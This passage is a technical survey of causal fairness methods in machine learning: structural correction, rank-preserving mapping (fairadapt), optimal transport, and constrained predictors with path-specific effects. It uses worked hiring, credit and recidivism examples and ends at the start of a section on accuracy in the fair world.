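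Those rates also have a drawback, because two people with the same degree get predictions that differ by 20 points. To justify this, the modeller has to claim that a degree means more in group 1, where fewer people had the chance to get one. Averaging needs only the distribution p*, whereas any method that keeps more of M must assume something about what each person's features would have been in the fair world.

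## Mapping a person's features to the fair distribution

Chiappa and Gillam propose correcting each person's record instead of averaging. The modeller estimates what the person's features would have been in the fair world and predicts from those estimates. This requires separating the part of the record that comes from the unfair effect from the part that would have been there anyway.

### Structural correction

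Chiappa and Gillam start from *structural equations*, which describe how each variable arises from its causes. Each equation contains a *noise term*, which stands for everything about the person that affects the variable but is not among its listed causes. The correction takes four steps:

1. Infer the person's noise terms from her recorded features.
2. Set the sensitive attribute to its baseline value along the unfair arrows only.
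3. Recompute the features further down the graph, keeping the noise terms.
4. Predict the outcome from the recomputed features.

Take the earlier example in which women lose two years of work experience on average, and each year adds three points to a test score. Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, and suppose that

M = 10 − 2A + u₁

L = 40 + 2A + 3M + u₂

Y = 10 − 4A + 2M + 0.5L,

where M is years of experience, L is the test score, Y is the employer's predicted rating, and u₁ and u₂ are noise terms. The modeller regards gender's effects on experience and directly on the rating as unfair, but accepts its direct effect on the test score.

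A woman with nine years of experience and a score of 70 has u₁ = 1, because women average eight years, and u₂ = 1, because women with nine years average 69 points. Without a correction, the model predicts a rating of 59 for her. With the unfair arrow into experience switched off, she has 11 years, and the two additional years raise her score by six points to 76. That score still includes the two points that women gain through the fair arrow. With the direct penalty also removed, her predicted rating is 10 + 22 + 38 = 70.

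The correction adds 11 points, which cancels the unfair effect of −4 − 2 × (2 + 3 × 0.5) = −11. In a linear model, structural correction is therefore the same as subtracting the path-specific effect from the prediction. Every woman gains the same 11 points, so the order among women does not change. In non-linear models the path-specific effect can be very hard to compute, but the four steps do not require it.

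Chiappa and Gillam contrast this with a constraint that Kilbertus and colleagues proposed in 2017, which cancels out the influence of experience. In the example, each year of experience adds 1.5 points to the rating through the test score, so the modeller would give experience a direct weight of −1.5. The resulting predictor needs no corrected features, but applicants get no credit for experience.

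### When the equations are wrong

The noise terms are whatever the equations fail to explain, so a wrong equation gives them the wrong values. Suppose half of the men and half of the women are young. Men average 5 years of experience when young and 15 when older, while women average 5 and 11. A linear model with one effect for gender and one for age estimates that being a woman lowers experience by two years, so the correction adds two years to every woman's record. Young women, who had lost nothing, now average 7 years against young men's 5. Older women, who had lost four years, average 13 against older men's 15. The other two years of the older women's loss are in their noise terms, which the correction preserves.

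Chiappa and Gillam warn that with such a mismatch "fairness is most likely not achieved". To address this, they add a *latent variable* H, an unrecorded quantity that the model infers, to the equation of each feature that needs correcting. During training, they penalise the difference between H's distributions for men and women, as measured by the *maximum mean discrepancy*. For prediction, they keep the person's H instead of her noise term. In a simulation without the penalty, H included the missing part of the equation, just as the noise had.

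However, the penalty would not help in the example, because it detects only errors that make the overall distribution of noise differ between men and women. The linear model leaves an average noise of +1 for young women and older men, and −1 for older women and young men. The correction is therefore wrong at both ages, but men and women have the same overall distribution of noise.

In the full method, neural networks replace the linear equations. One network infers a probability distribution for a new person's latent variables from her features. The method draws several hundred values from that distribution, recomputes her features for each, and averages the predictions. This averages over uncertainty about one person's latent variables, whereas Nabi and Shpitser average over everyone with the same W.

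Chiappa and Gillam first tested the method on 4,526 applications to Berkeley, to which they had added direct discrimination against women. Predictions from sex and department were 71.6% accurate. Predictions from department alone were 67.9% accurate, which is the target for a fair predictor. To see how much information would be lost, they mapped the choice of department to a latent variable and back. Their method still reached 67.1%, and the 0.8-point difference is within sampling error for a test set of 1,026 people.

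The census data were harder. The modellers switched the penalty on after 5,000 training steps. The last column gives the discrepancy between the sexes in the latent variable for marital status, multiplied by 10,000:

| Training steps | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.88% | 81.66% | 610.85 |
| 8,000 | 82.85% | 80.21% | 6.73 |
| 15,000 | 82.71% | 79.41% | 2.97 |
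| 20,000 | 80.60% | 73.98% | 3.19 |

The corrected predictor's accuracy of 79% to 80% is clearly better than the 72% that Nabi and Shpitser obtained by averaging. With longer training, accuracy fell below the 76% that a constant prediction achieves, while the discrepancy stayed about the same. The last 5,000 steps therefore seem to have removed useful information without removing more unfair information. Chiappa and Gillam left open whether this is a defect of the penalty or a necessary result of making the distributions alike. They did not report how much of the unfair effect remained in the predictions, so we cannot tell from the accuracy figures when, or whether, the predictor became fair.

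Nabi and colleagues object that assumptions about latent variables are often hard to verify, whereas their rewritten outcome model requires only the causal graph. The objection is correct, but their alternative removes an average effect and does not estimate what one woman's experience would have been. To estimate that, a modeller has to assume that something about her would have stayed the same in the fair world.

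### Matching ranks

One way to map a person's features to the fair distribution is to preserve her rank within her own group. In *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, Plečko and Meinshausen (2019) assume that a woman who is better educated than 60% of women would, as a man, have been better educated than 60% of men. Their software, *fairadapt*, gives her the education of a man at that rank. Men are then the *reference group*, the group whose feature distribution everyone is mapped to.

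Write F(m | a, c) for the share of people in group a with baseline features c whose value is at most m, and F⁻¹ for the inverse, which turns a rank back into a value. If a' is the reference group, the mapped value of the mediator is

m̃ = F⁻¹( F(m | a, c) | a', c ).

The test score depends on experience, so it comes next:

l̃ = F⁻¹( F(l | a, c, m) | a', c, m̃ ).

The modeller finds the rank of the woman's score among women with her recorded experience, then takes the score at the same rank among men with her mapped experience. The modeller goes through the whole graph this way, mapping causes before their effects.

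If both groups vary equally around their averages, matching ranks gives the same result as keeping the noise term. But suppose experience follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two years for women and three for men. The woman with nine years is half a standard deviation above the women's average. Matching ranks would give her 11.5 years, the experience of a man at the same rank among men, whereas the linear correction gave her 11.

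These formulas remove all of gender's influence on a feature. If the modeller considers the influence fair, they can leave the feature as recorded. Plečko and Meinshausen call such a feature a *resolving variable*. They also sketch a version that applies to single arrows. For example, Black defendants may have more prior convictions partly because the police patrol their neighbourhoods more. A modeller could map only the amount of policing, and let the number of convictions change only as far as policing affects it.

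Features left unmapped can become stand-ins for gender in training. Suppose gender also influences people's hobbies, and the modeller leaves hobbies as recorded. If the training outcomes also remain unmapped, they still contain the effect of women's lost experience. The mapped experience no longer shows who lost years, so a regression gives weight to hobbies because they indicate gender, even if they have no effect on the outcome. Plečko and Meinshausen therefore advise training either on entirely unmapped records or on records with both features and outcomes mapped. In both cases, the predictor then receives the mapped features of new people.

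If there are no resolving variables, the mapped features have the same distribution in both groups. Any predictor that uses only these features then produces the same distribution of predictions for each group, including among new people from the observed population, which fixes the failure in the worked example. Both distances in the earlier bound on the gap, r(TV₀ + TV₁), become zero once new people's features follow the fair distribution. Plečko and Meinshausen prove that this equality between groups holds even if their assumption about ranks is false.

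The proof assumes that the modeller knows the ranks exactly and that nothing in the graph influences the sensitive attribute. The second condition failed in the census data, where the women were younger than the men and more often Black. To satisfy it, Plečko and Meinshausen kept only white people and matched men to women by age, which reduced the data from 48,842 people to 26,052.

The method preserves ranks only among people with the same values for a feature's causes. Plečko and Meinshausen list several non-white men aged 30 from the Broward County data, with white defendants as the reference group. The method changed one man's number of prior offences from 17 to 13 and another's from 20 to 11, which reversed their order. The second man had two juvenile felonies, which the method mapped to zero. That probably explains the reversal, because the method then based his number of prior offences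 on those of white men without juvenile felonies.

### Predicting for a new person

*Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker, 2023) uses nearly the same formulas but interprets them differently. Its fair world directly changes a woman's features and outcome to the values that men of her rank have, with no claim about what she would have been like as a man. This avoids the objection that nobody can intervene on gender. The mapped values are the same, but the justification for them becomes a judgement about what she should be credited with.

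They also estimate ranks more simply. Take a woman who applies for a loan, with men as the reference group. To map the amount she asks for, the modeller does the following:

1. Predict the amount from her age, using a model fitted to women, and subtract the prediction from her actual amount. The difference is her *residual*.
2. Find the rank of her residual among the residuals of women in the training records.
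3. Take the men's residual at the same rank.
4. Add it to the amount that a model fitted to men predicts for her age.

The modeller maps her savings in the same way and enters both mapped features into a predictor that was trained on mapped records and does not use gender. Men's features stay as they are. The method ranks women of all ages together, so it assumes that residuals vary equally at every age. *fairadapt* avoids this assumption by estimating the whole distribution of the feature at each age, which is harder.

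Bothmann and colleagues compared the two in 1,000 simulations of lending, each with 10,000 training records. In half of the comparison, the graph was wrong because it left out an effect of gender on age. The gaps below are average differences in predictions between men and women, with the range that contained 95% of the simulations:

| | No mapping | Residual method | *fairadapt* |
|---|---|---|---|
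| Gap, correct graph | 11.2 points | −0.2 (−1.5 to 1.2) | 0.1 (−2.7 to 2.9) |
| Gap, wrong graph | 17.2 points | 3.6 (2.0 to 5.1) | 5.6 (2.4 to 8.8) |

They conclude that *fairadapt* reduces discrimination less. With the correct graph, however, its average gap is slightly closer to zero, and its weakness is that its results vary more between simulations. The residual method also had an advantage because it used the same types of model that generated the data. Neither result tests the assumption about ranks, because each woman in the simulated fair world has the value at her own rank among men, which keeps ranks the same by construction.

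*Privilege Scores* used 50 simulated datasets of 1,000 people each to test how accurately the two methods estimate the difference between a person's prediction in the real world and in the fair world. With the correct graph, both methods were almost exactly right on average. But their mean squared errors were 0.011 for *fairadapt* and 0.012 for the residual method, so the estimate for a typical person was wrong by 10 or 11 percentage points. With a wrong graph, the typical error rose to about 15 points for *fairadapt* and 13 for the residual method.

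Bothmann and colleagues mapped women's features to men's in 1,000 real German credit records. A 22-year-old woman with low savings had asked for a loan of 1,567 marks. Mapping raised the amount to 2,095 marks and moved her out of the low-savings category, and her predicted chance of being a good risk rose from 58% to 79%. *fairadapt* raised another young woman's chance from 49% to 77%. With the residual method, every woman's prediction rose, by differing amounts, and men's did not change significantly on average. Savings changed far more than loan amounts. Bothmann and colleagues chose the causal graph only for illustration, so these numbers are not evidence of discrimination by German banks.

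The share of the correction that comes from mapping new people's features varies greatly between datasets. *Privilege Scores* applied the residual method to 14,758 mortgage applications from Louisiana. Non-white applicants' predicted chance of getting a loan was on average 25 percentage points lower in the real world than in the estimated fair world. Mapping their features accounted for only 7 of these points, and using a predictor trained on mapped records accounted for the other 18. Among 22,407 law students, Black students' predicted chance of passing the bar exam was 15 points lower in the real world, and mapping their features accounted for 13 of these points, 11 of them through the law school admission test. Skipping the mapping of new people would therefore lose most of the correction in the law school data, but a fairly small part of it in the mortgage data.

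### Transport maps

Matching ranks is a special case of *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. In fair prediction, the cost is usually a distance between people's recorded and mapped features. Plečko and Meinshausen point out that matching ranks minimises this cost for a single continuous feature. A transport map can also move several features at once, and computing it does not require a causal graph.

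*Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) argues that such maps can replace structural counterfactuals when the causal model is unknown. This requires that the structural counterfactuals move one group's distribution onto the other's, which the paper argues is true in almost all fairness problems. But many maps can do that, and the optimal transport map, which changes features as little as possible overall, need not agree with the causal model. The paper proves its guarantees for an idealised setting and otherwise recommends optimal transport as an approximation.

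In the linear example, women average 8 years of experience and 66 points on the test, and men average 10 years and 70 points. The map that minimizes the average squared distance adds two years and four points to every woman's record. The woman who scored 70 then has 74 points instead of the 76 she got from structural correction. This eliminates women's fair two-point advantage, because without a graph the map removes the entire difference between the groups. In more complex cases, the result also depends on how many test points are treated as equal to one year of experience.

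In practice, the modeller computes the map from samples, so it may not cover new people. Suppose the records contain women with 6, 8 and 11 years of experience and men with 7, 10 and 14. The optimal transport map sends 6 to 7, 8 to 10 and 11 to 14, but it does not specify a value for a new female applicant with nine years. Copying the nearest recorded woman would give her 10 years, but a woman with 9.6 years would get 14. Drawing a straight line between the recorded points would give the applicant 11.3 years and avoid this jump.

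With several features, it is less obvious how to map a person who is not in the training records. *A Consistent Extension of Discrete Optimal Transport Maps for Machine Learning Applications* (2021) extends the map to new observations while preserving its key properties, and proves that the extended map approaches the true one as the samples grow. The residual method needs no separate extension, because the modeller can rank any new person's residual among those in the training records.

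### Features with only a few values

Ranks are ambiguous when many people share the same value. In the hiring example, everyone with a degree is tied, and so is everyone without one. *fairadapt* breaks such ties at random, changing as few people's values as possible.

Suppose the modeller maps both groups to the fair distribution, in which 60% have a degree. Only 40% of group 1 have one, so they all keep it, and a lottery gives a degree to one in three of the others. In group 0, where 80% have a degree, one holder in four loses it. The employer's fair rule predicts 65% for applicants with a degree and 15% for those without. Averaged over the lottery, the predictions are:

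| | With a degree | Without a degree | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, mapped to 60% | 52.5% | 15% | 45% |
| Group 1, mapped to 60% | 65% | 31.7% | 45% |
| Group 0, mapped to group 0's 80% | 65% | 15% | 55% |
| Group 1, mapped to group 0's 80% | 65% | 48.3% | 55% |

Like averaging, mapping removes the 20-point gap between real applicants. But when the target is 60%, a recorded degree still raises the prediction by 37.5 points in group 0 and 33.3 points in group 1.

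Averaging over the lottery works for predicted probabilities but can fail for decisions. If the employer accepts everyone above 50%, the first two rows lead it to accept exactly the degree holders, which restores the earlier 40-point gap between the groups. If each applicant enters the lottery once instead, 60% of each group get a mapped degree, and the employer accepts exactly those people. Plečko and Meinshausen prefer the lottery for classification for this kind of reason. The drawback is that chance decides between applicants with identical records. More detailed records would reduce the need for the lottery, since exam marks, for example, could show the employer who had come close to earning a degree.

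Some categories, such as occupations, have no natural order. *fairadapt* can order them by the outcomes of people in the reference group, or it can give every change of category the same penalty. In the second case, several mappings may tie for the lowest total penalty, and nothing in the method determines which one to use.

### Choosing the reference group

Mapping both groups to group 0's share of degrees raises the average prediction from 45% to 55%. Also applying the employer's decision rule for group 0 to everyone raises it to 60%, that group's observed hiring rate. Using group 1's share of degrees and decision rule instead gives an average of 30%. The gap between groups is zero in all three cases. Bothmann and colleagues consider these choices equally valid for removing the effect of gender, and in their simulations the choice mainly shifted everyone's predictions up or down.

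That shift can greatly affect the people concerned. Plečko and Meinshausen use the example of predicting whether prisoners on parole will reoffend. If the reference group is white prisoners rather than Black prisoners, the model predicts fewer new offences, so a parole board with a fixed threshold would release more people.

If the number of places is fixed, shifting every prediction by the same amount doesn't change who gets a place, but the choice of reference group can still change how applicants are ranked. With group 0 as the reference, degree holders from both groups have a prediction of 65%. With group 1 as the reference and the same fair rule, the lottery treats half of group 0's degree holders as having no degree. Their average prediction falls to 40%, while degree holders in group 1 stay at 65%.

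The choice of reference group also determines whose records randomisation can change, because the reference group keeps its recorded values. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest that randomisation may be more acceptable if it benefits a disadvantaged group. They also describe a symmetric version that predicts each person's outcome once with each group as the reference and averages the two predictions. Chiappa and Gillam used a mixture of both sexes as the baseline for the Berkeley data because the discrimination they had added affected men as well as women.

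Bothmann and colleagues recommend mapping the smaller group to the larger one because the larger group's distribution is easier to estimate. Women made up 31% of their simulated applicants. When they mapped men to women, the residual method left an average gap of 0.7 points, compared with −0.2 when they mapped women to men.

### Comparison with counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires a person's prediction to be the same in the real world and in a world where she belonged to a different group. *What Is Fairness?*, by Bothmann and colleagues, distinguishes this counterfactual world from the fair world. In the counterfactual world, the person changes groups but the causal relations stay the same, including the discriminatory ones. In the fair world, she stays in her group, but belonging to it no longer affects her features or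 her outcome.

Mapped predictions can still satisfy Kusner's definition of counterfactual fairness. If ranks persist, a woman at the 60th percentile of women would have been at the 60th percentile of men had she been a man. Both versions of her have the same mapped features, so they receive the same prediction. But a useless predictor, such as one that predicts 45% for everybody, is also counterfactually fair. Bothmann and colleagues therefore regard counterfactual fairness as necessary but not sufficient, and also require predictions to be accurate for each individual in the fair world. Chiappa and Gillam's version applies only to the unfair paths, so a person's group may still change her prediction through its fair effects on her features.

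### What preserving ranks assumes

Plečko and Meinshausen write that their assumption about ranks cannot be tested even in principle. The hiring example shows why. In group 1, 40% of applicants have a degree, and 60% would have one in the fair world. Let x be the share of current degree holders who would also have a degree in the fair world, and y the share of the others who would gain one. The two percentages imply only that

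0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6.

Many pairs of x and y satisfy this equation, and each leads to different predictions for group 1:

| Degrees in the two worlds | x | y | Prediction with a degree | Prediction without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks persist | 100% | 33% | 65% | 31.7% |
| Weaker link | 75% | 50% | 52.5% | 40% |
| No link | 60% | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Complete reversal | 0% | 100% | 15% | 65% |

The group average is 45% in every row, so equality between groups does not depend on the assumption. "No link" gives the same predictions as averaging over degrees. Averaging and rank matching therefore fit the same data but differ in how much they assume a person's real degree reveals about the fair world.

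Nobody observes the same applicant in both worlds, so more records cannot show which row is right. Even a trial that gave extra money to randomly chosen schools would show only how many more pupils earned degrees, not which graduates would have earned one without the money. Marks from before the trial could narrow the range by showing whether the additional degrees went to pupils who had already been doing well.

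Plečko and Meinshausen defend the assumption on other grounds. It keeps the mapped data as close as possible to the original and preserves the order among people whose features have the same causes. They add that much of what the noise represents, such as genes and parenting, would have been the same if a woman had been born male. They also doubt it could be fair for very successful people to lose their high ranks in the counterfactual world. The first two arguments show that the mapping is convenient, but they give no reason to think it would be true of anyone. The third is doubtful for parenting, since many parents treat sons and daughters differently.

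The assumption is most plausible when the unfair effect is about the same for everyone in a group, as when an examiner takes five points off every woman's test. It is less plausible for degrees in group 1, where bad schools may have held some people back more than others. Suppose most people who earned degrees had parents who could pay for private schooling. With better public schools, some more able pupils from poorer families would have overtaken them, but matching ranks still places those pupils below them.

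## Imposing the fairness constraint on the observed distribution

Mapping changes a new applicant's record to suit a predictor built for the fair distribution p*. A modeller can instead skip p* and choose the predictor with the lowest average loss among those whose unfair effect is zero in the observed distribution p. New applicants come from p, so the guarantee applies to them without any change to their recorded features. Nabi and Benkeser derived the form of this predictor for path-specific effects.

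### The best predictor without an unfair effect

Let h₀ be the most accurate predictor without any constraint. For squared error, it is the average outcome among people with the same features. The constrained problem is to

minimise E[(Y − h)²] subject to E[v h] = 0,

where v is the factor by which inverse probability weighting multiplies each person's outcome. E[v h] is then the unfair effect in the predictions h. For the direct effect of A with baseline a',

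v = ± [1 / p(a | c)] · [p(m | a', c) / p(m | a, c)],

with a minus sign for people in the baseline group and a plus sign for the others. If the whole effect of A is unfair, the second fraction drops out.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to put a price λ on the unfair effect and minimise the *Lagrangian*,

E[(Y − h)²] + λ E[v h].

At the minimum, a tiny change in any one prediction must leave this sum unchanged. This gives 2(h − h₀) + λv = 0, so h = h₀ − λv/2. The constraint then determines λ, and the solution is

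h = h₀ − U v / E[v²],

where U is the unfair effect in h₀. The squared error rises by U²/E[v²].

In the hiring example, the employer hires 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1, and we treated the whole gap as unfair, so U = −0.30. The groups are equally large, so v is −2 for group 0 and +2 for group 1, and E[v²] = 4. The formula therefore adds 0.15 to every prediction for group 1 and subtracts 0.15 from every prediction for group 0. The predicted hiring rates become 75% with a degree and 25% without one in group 1, and 55% and 5% in group 0. Both groups now average 45%. We used these same rates earlier as an example of relabelled records, and they equalise the averages with the smallest increase in mean squared error.

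As with the relabelled records, the guarantee covers only the predicted probabilities, so a gap returns if the employer rounds them to yes or no.

Closing only part of the gap adds much less error, because the increase in squared error grows with the square of the effect removed. Halving the gap to 15 points raises the squared error by 0.0056, a quarter of the 0.0225 added by closing it completely. The solution is then an equal mixture of the unconstrained predictor and the fair one. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) uses the same kind of mixture for a stronger constraint, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group.

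Squared error can push predictions below 0% or above 100%. For yes-or-no outcomes, Nabi and Benkeser also solve the problem for *cross-entropy*, the loss that logistic regression minimises. This keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. In the example, it gives 51% and 12% for group 0 and 74% and 23% for group 1. Both groups then average 43.6%, so this version also lowers the overall rate slightly.

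### Which effects the constraint covers

The solution for the hiring example has no total effect, but only because two effects cancel. Group 1 loses 20 points through having fewer degrees and gains 20 points directly. An employer that objects to direct effects in either direction needs a different constraint. These are the most accurate predictors under several constraints, with predictions for applicants with and without a degree:

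| Constraint | Group 0 | Group 1 | Increase in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70%, 20% | 60%, 10% | 0 |
| No total effect | 55%, 5% | 75%, 25% | 0.0225 |
| No direct effect | 66.3%, 16.3% | 67.5%, 11.3% | 0.0019 |
| No direct effect, indirect effect unchanged | 65%, 15% | 65%, 15% | 0.0025 |
| No direct effect and no indirect effect | 55%, 5% | 45%, 45% | 0.0525 |

In the third row, the direct effect is zero only on average. Among applicants without a degree, group 1 still gets 5 points less than group 0. The indirect effect, which the employer considers fair in this case, has also grown from 20 to 22.5 points.

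Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, rule out such side effects by requiring every effect that is not unfair to keep the size it has in the data. In the example, this produces the rule 0.15 + 0.5M, which ignores group membership. In the last row, both paths are unfair. The indirect effect, as Plečko and Bareinboim define it, depends on how the predictor treats members of group 1, so a degree can no longer count for that group, although it still counts for group 0.

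Plečko and Bareinboim also split the loss of accuracy between the paths. Here, removing the direct effect narrows the gap by 10 points and reduces accuracy by 0.0025. Removing the indirect effect as well closes the other 20 points and reduces accuracy by a further 0.05, ten times as much per point. They computed such ratios on several real datasets and concluded that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension.

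A predictor cannot always keep the fair effects intact. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* proves that a predictor can remove a forbidden direct path and preserve an allowed one only if the process behind the data meets a certain condition. For example, these two requirements conflict if a degree is worth 50 points in group 0 and 30 in group 1. A predictor that ignores group membership must give a degree the same value in both groups, so it cannot preserve both effects.

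### Who bears the correction

The formula changes predictions most where v is large, that is, where a group is rare among people with the same features. Nabi and Benkeser illustrate this with a feature x spread evenly between −2 and 2. Group 1 makes up 12% of people at x = −2 and 88% at x = 2. The average outcome is 0.5 + 0.2x, plus 0.75 for group 1, and this whole group effect is unfair.

Predicting for everyone as if they belonged to group 0 would remove the effect but raise the squared error by 0.28, while the optimal adjustment raises it by only 0.10. But the optimal adjustment treats people unevenly. At x = 0, members of group 0 still get predictions 0.22 lower than members of group 1. At x = 2, where group 0 is rare, its members get predictions 0.52 higher. The average effect is zero because these gaps cancel.

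Nabi and Benkeser acknowledge that some groups will bear the "brunt" of the correction, and suggest that constraints at each level of the features may sometimes be more suitable. In the hiring example, the best predictor with no direct effect at either level of education raises the squared error by just 0.0021, compared with 0.0019 for removing the effect only on average.

### Estimating the adjustment

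In practice, the modeller has to estimate every part of the formula:

1. Fit a model of the outcome, using any machine learning method, to get h₀.
2. Fit models of the sensitive attribute and the relevant mediators, and compute v for each person.
3. Average v² over the records.
4. Estimate the unfair effect U.
5. Subtract U v / E[v²] from each prediction.

For cross-entropy, the modeller instead tries many values of λ and keeps the one that brings the estimated effect closest to zero. Either way, the outcome model needs no special training, unlike in constrained maximum likelihood.

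The choice of estimator in step 4 matters if the outcome model is wrong. Suppose the effect in the data is −0.30, but the effect in a badly fitting model's predictions is only −0.20. Correcting those predictions for −0.30 would leave an effect of +0.10. The modeller therefore needs the effect in the fitted predictions, which the plug-in estimator provides. Inverse probability weighting and the triply robust estimator, which Nabi and Shpitser recommended for this situation, can return the effect in the data instead.

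Nabi and Benkeser tested this in simulations with an unfair effect of 0.96, using 1,000 datasets at each of five sizes from 100 to 1,600 records. When all the models were correct, the error approached the lowest possible value and the unfair effect approached zero. When they left an interaction out of the outcome model, no estimator reached the lowest error. The plug-in estimator and a variant that weights predictions instead of recorded outcomes still brought the unfair effect close to zero in large samples. Ordinary weighting did not, and under the triply robust estimator the effect seemed to approach a value above zero. In another simulation, with 100 features and an unfair effect of 1.19, the plug-in estimator and the variant that weights predictions did best in small samples.

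Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues (2024) set out the general theory in *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models* and applied it to the Broward County reoffending data. Race had a direct effect of 4.4 percentage points on reoffending. In the test data, constrained maximum likelihood reduced this to 0.13 points and their new method reduced it to exactly zero. The zero is exact probably because they measured the effect with the same estimates they used to remove it, so it does not test those estimates. More usefully, their method was better at ranking people who reoffended above people who did not.

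### Limiting the effect on each person

To rule out individual effects that cancel out when averaged, Chikahara and colleagues limit the *probability of individual unfairness*, which is the chance that a person's yes-or-no decision would change if the sensitive attribute changed along the unfair paths.

Let α be the share of people the classifier would accept if everyone had the baseline value of the attribute, and β the share it would accept if the attribute then changed along the unfair paths only. In the hiring example, if the employer accepts applicants with the predicted probabilities of 55%, 5%, 75% and 25%, both shares are 45%. The same people might be accepted in both cases, leaving nobody affected, or the two groups might not overlap, and 90% of applicants would get a different decision.

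Nobody observes both decisions for the same person, so the data cannot show which is true. Chikahara and colleagues prove that the probability of individual unfairness is at most

2[α(1 − β) + β(1 − α)],

which is twice what it would be if the two decisions were independent. They add an estimate of the bracketed expression to the training loss as a penalty. This requires no assumption about the form of the structural equations, unlike Chiappa and Gillam's correction. If there are hidden common causes, the penalty can sometimes use upper and lower bounds on α and β instead.

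These are the accuracies of neural networks on two real datasets, in per cent:

| | German credit | Census income |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 81.0 | 83.2 |
| Limit on the average effect | 78.0 | 81.2 |
| Penalty on individual unfairness | 75.0 | 75.2 |
| Chiappa and Gillam's correction | 76.0 | 73.4 |
| Dropping the features on unfair paths | 73.0 | 74.7 |

Both the average effect and the upper bound came close to zero with the penalty, but the bound stayed large with the limit on the average effect. Chikahara and colleagues conclude that their method guarantees individual fairness with a slight loss of accuracy.

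The loss of accuracy looks larger than that. On the census data, the penalised network was slightly less accurate than always predicting low income, probably because the bound is close to zero only if α and β are both close to 0 or both close to 1. To keep the bound below 10% in the hiring example, the employer would have to accept at most about 2.6% of applicants or at least about 97.4%. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. An employer that accepted the oldest 45% of applicants would treat nobody differently because of the sensitive attribute, since the attribute doesn't affect age, but the bound would be 99%.

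Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) use more information about each person in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. They assume that a student's underlying ability is independent of group and can be determined from her features and group. Among students of equal ability, they require predictions to have the same distribution in every group. The most accurate predictor that meets this requirement matches the ranks of predictions instead of features. Suppose a student's predicted grade is at the 70th percentile for her group and ability, which is 3.4 in her group and 3.0 in a second group of equal size. She gets 3.2, the average of the two.

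A test on law students compared two ways of estimating ability. With a structural causal model, the method raised the prediction error by 5.4% and removed 99% of the unfairness. With a neural network, it raised the error by only 0.2% but removed only 80% of the unfairness. Both unfairness figures compare students with equal estimated ability, so they don't measure the accuracy of those estimates. The method also needs a lot of data, because its guaranteed limit on unfairness is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of records. Halving that limit takes about eight times as many records.

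### Comparison with mapping

In the hiring example, three methods give both groups an average of 45%, but they retain different amounts of information. The constraint raises the squared error by 0.0225, mapping both groups to a 60% share of degrees raises it by 0.0271, and averaging over degrees raises it by 0.0725. The constraint preserves the full value of a degree in each group, while mapping reduces it by a quarter in group 0 and a third in group 1. But mapping leaves smaller differences between people with the same education. Degree holders in group 1 get 12.5 points more than those in group 0 under mapping, and 20 points more under the constraint.

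Both methods require each new applicant's group. Mapping uses it to find her rank, and the constraint uses it to choose her adjustment. Without it, the employer in the example could close the gap only by giving everyone the same prediction. Using group membership this openly may also be unlawful. Adding 15 points for one group and subtracting 15 for the other looks like disparate treatment, if that term means a direct effect of the protected attribute.

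The constraint requires fewer causal assumptions. It does not require structural equations or that a person's rank persist in the fair world. When the whole effect is unfair and nothing influences the sensitive attribute, it requires only the average prediction in each group. For effects along particular paths, it still relies on the causal graph, the absence of hidden common causes and an identified effect. It also requires members of both groups at every combination of features, since otherwise v is infinite for some people. Nabi and Benkeser consider the need for a known graph a potential weakness and call for ways to check how sensitive the results are to hidden causes.

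Without a model of the fair world, the modeller has less basis for deciding how high predictions should be. Under squared error, the adjustments average to zero, so the overall hiring rate stays at the observed 45%. Mapping lets the modeller argue for a higher rate by taking group 0 as the reference. Under the constraint, the modeller also has a weaker justification for each individual prediction. If a degree holder from group 0 sees her prediction fall from 70% to 55%, the modeller can tell her only that this was the most accurate way to close the gap. With mapping, the modeller could give her an account of what her record would have been in a fair world, although nobody can check it.

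## Judging fair-world predictions by real and by hypothetical outcomes

Modellers usually judge a predictor by comparing its predictions with what later happened. In the hiring example, averaging over degrees gives every applicant a prediction of 45%. The employer actually hires 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1, so the prediction is 15 percentage points too low for group 0 and 15 too high for group 1. Under the fair distribution p*, both groups have a hiring rate of 45%, so the prediction is right for both. But checking predictions against p* is much harder, because nobody can collect outcomes from it.

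### Calibration

A predictor is *calibrated* if its probabilities match real frequencies, so that about 10% of the people given a 10% prediction have the outcome. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) discusses a version that compares groups, in which white and Black loan applicants with an estimated 10% chance of default should default at similar rates. The 45% prediction is calibrated for all applicants together, because 45% is the average of 60% and 30%, but not within either group.

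This kind of error costs a lender money. Suppose a fair-world model predicts that 10% of borrowers in each group will default, but 5% of group 0 and 15% of group 1 actually do. A lender that recovers nothing from defaulters and charges 11.1% interest would break even if the prediction were right. Instead, on average, it gains about $56 on each $1,000 loan to group 0 and loses about $56 on each one to group 1. In effect, group 0's borrowers subsidise group 1's. Some people may want such a subsidy, but the lender can measure it only from real defaults.

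For a court, the recorded outcome may be wrong. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly for minor drug use. Suppose 30% of each group reoffend, and police arrest half of the reoffenders in one group and 80% in the other. The rearrest rates are then 15% and 24%. A model calibrated to arrests reproduces this difference, but one that gives both groups the same prediction describes their behaviour better. The lender's case is different because a recorded default means the borrower did fail to repay, even if discrimination lowered her income.

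Calibration also permits some kinds of discrimination. Suppose half the residents of a neighbourhood have a 2% risk of default and half have an 18% risk. A bank that looks only at the neighbourhood estimates everyone's risk at 10%, which is calibrated. If it lends only to people whose estimated risk is below 5%, it turns away all the residents with a 2% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood to keep out minority applicants.

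### Measuring accuracy in the fair world

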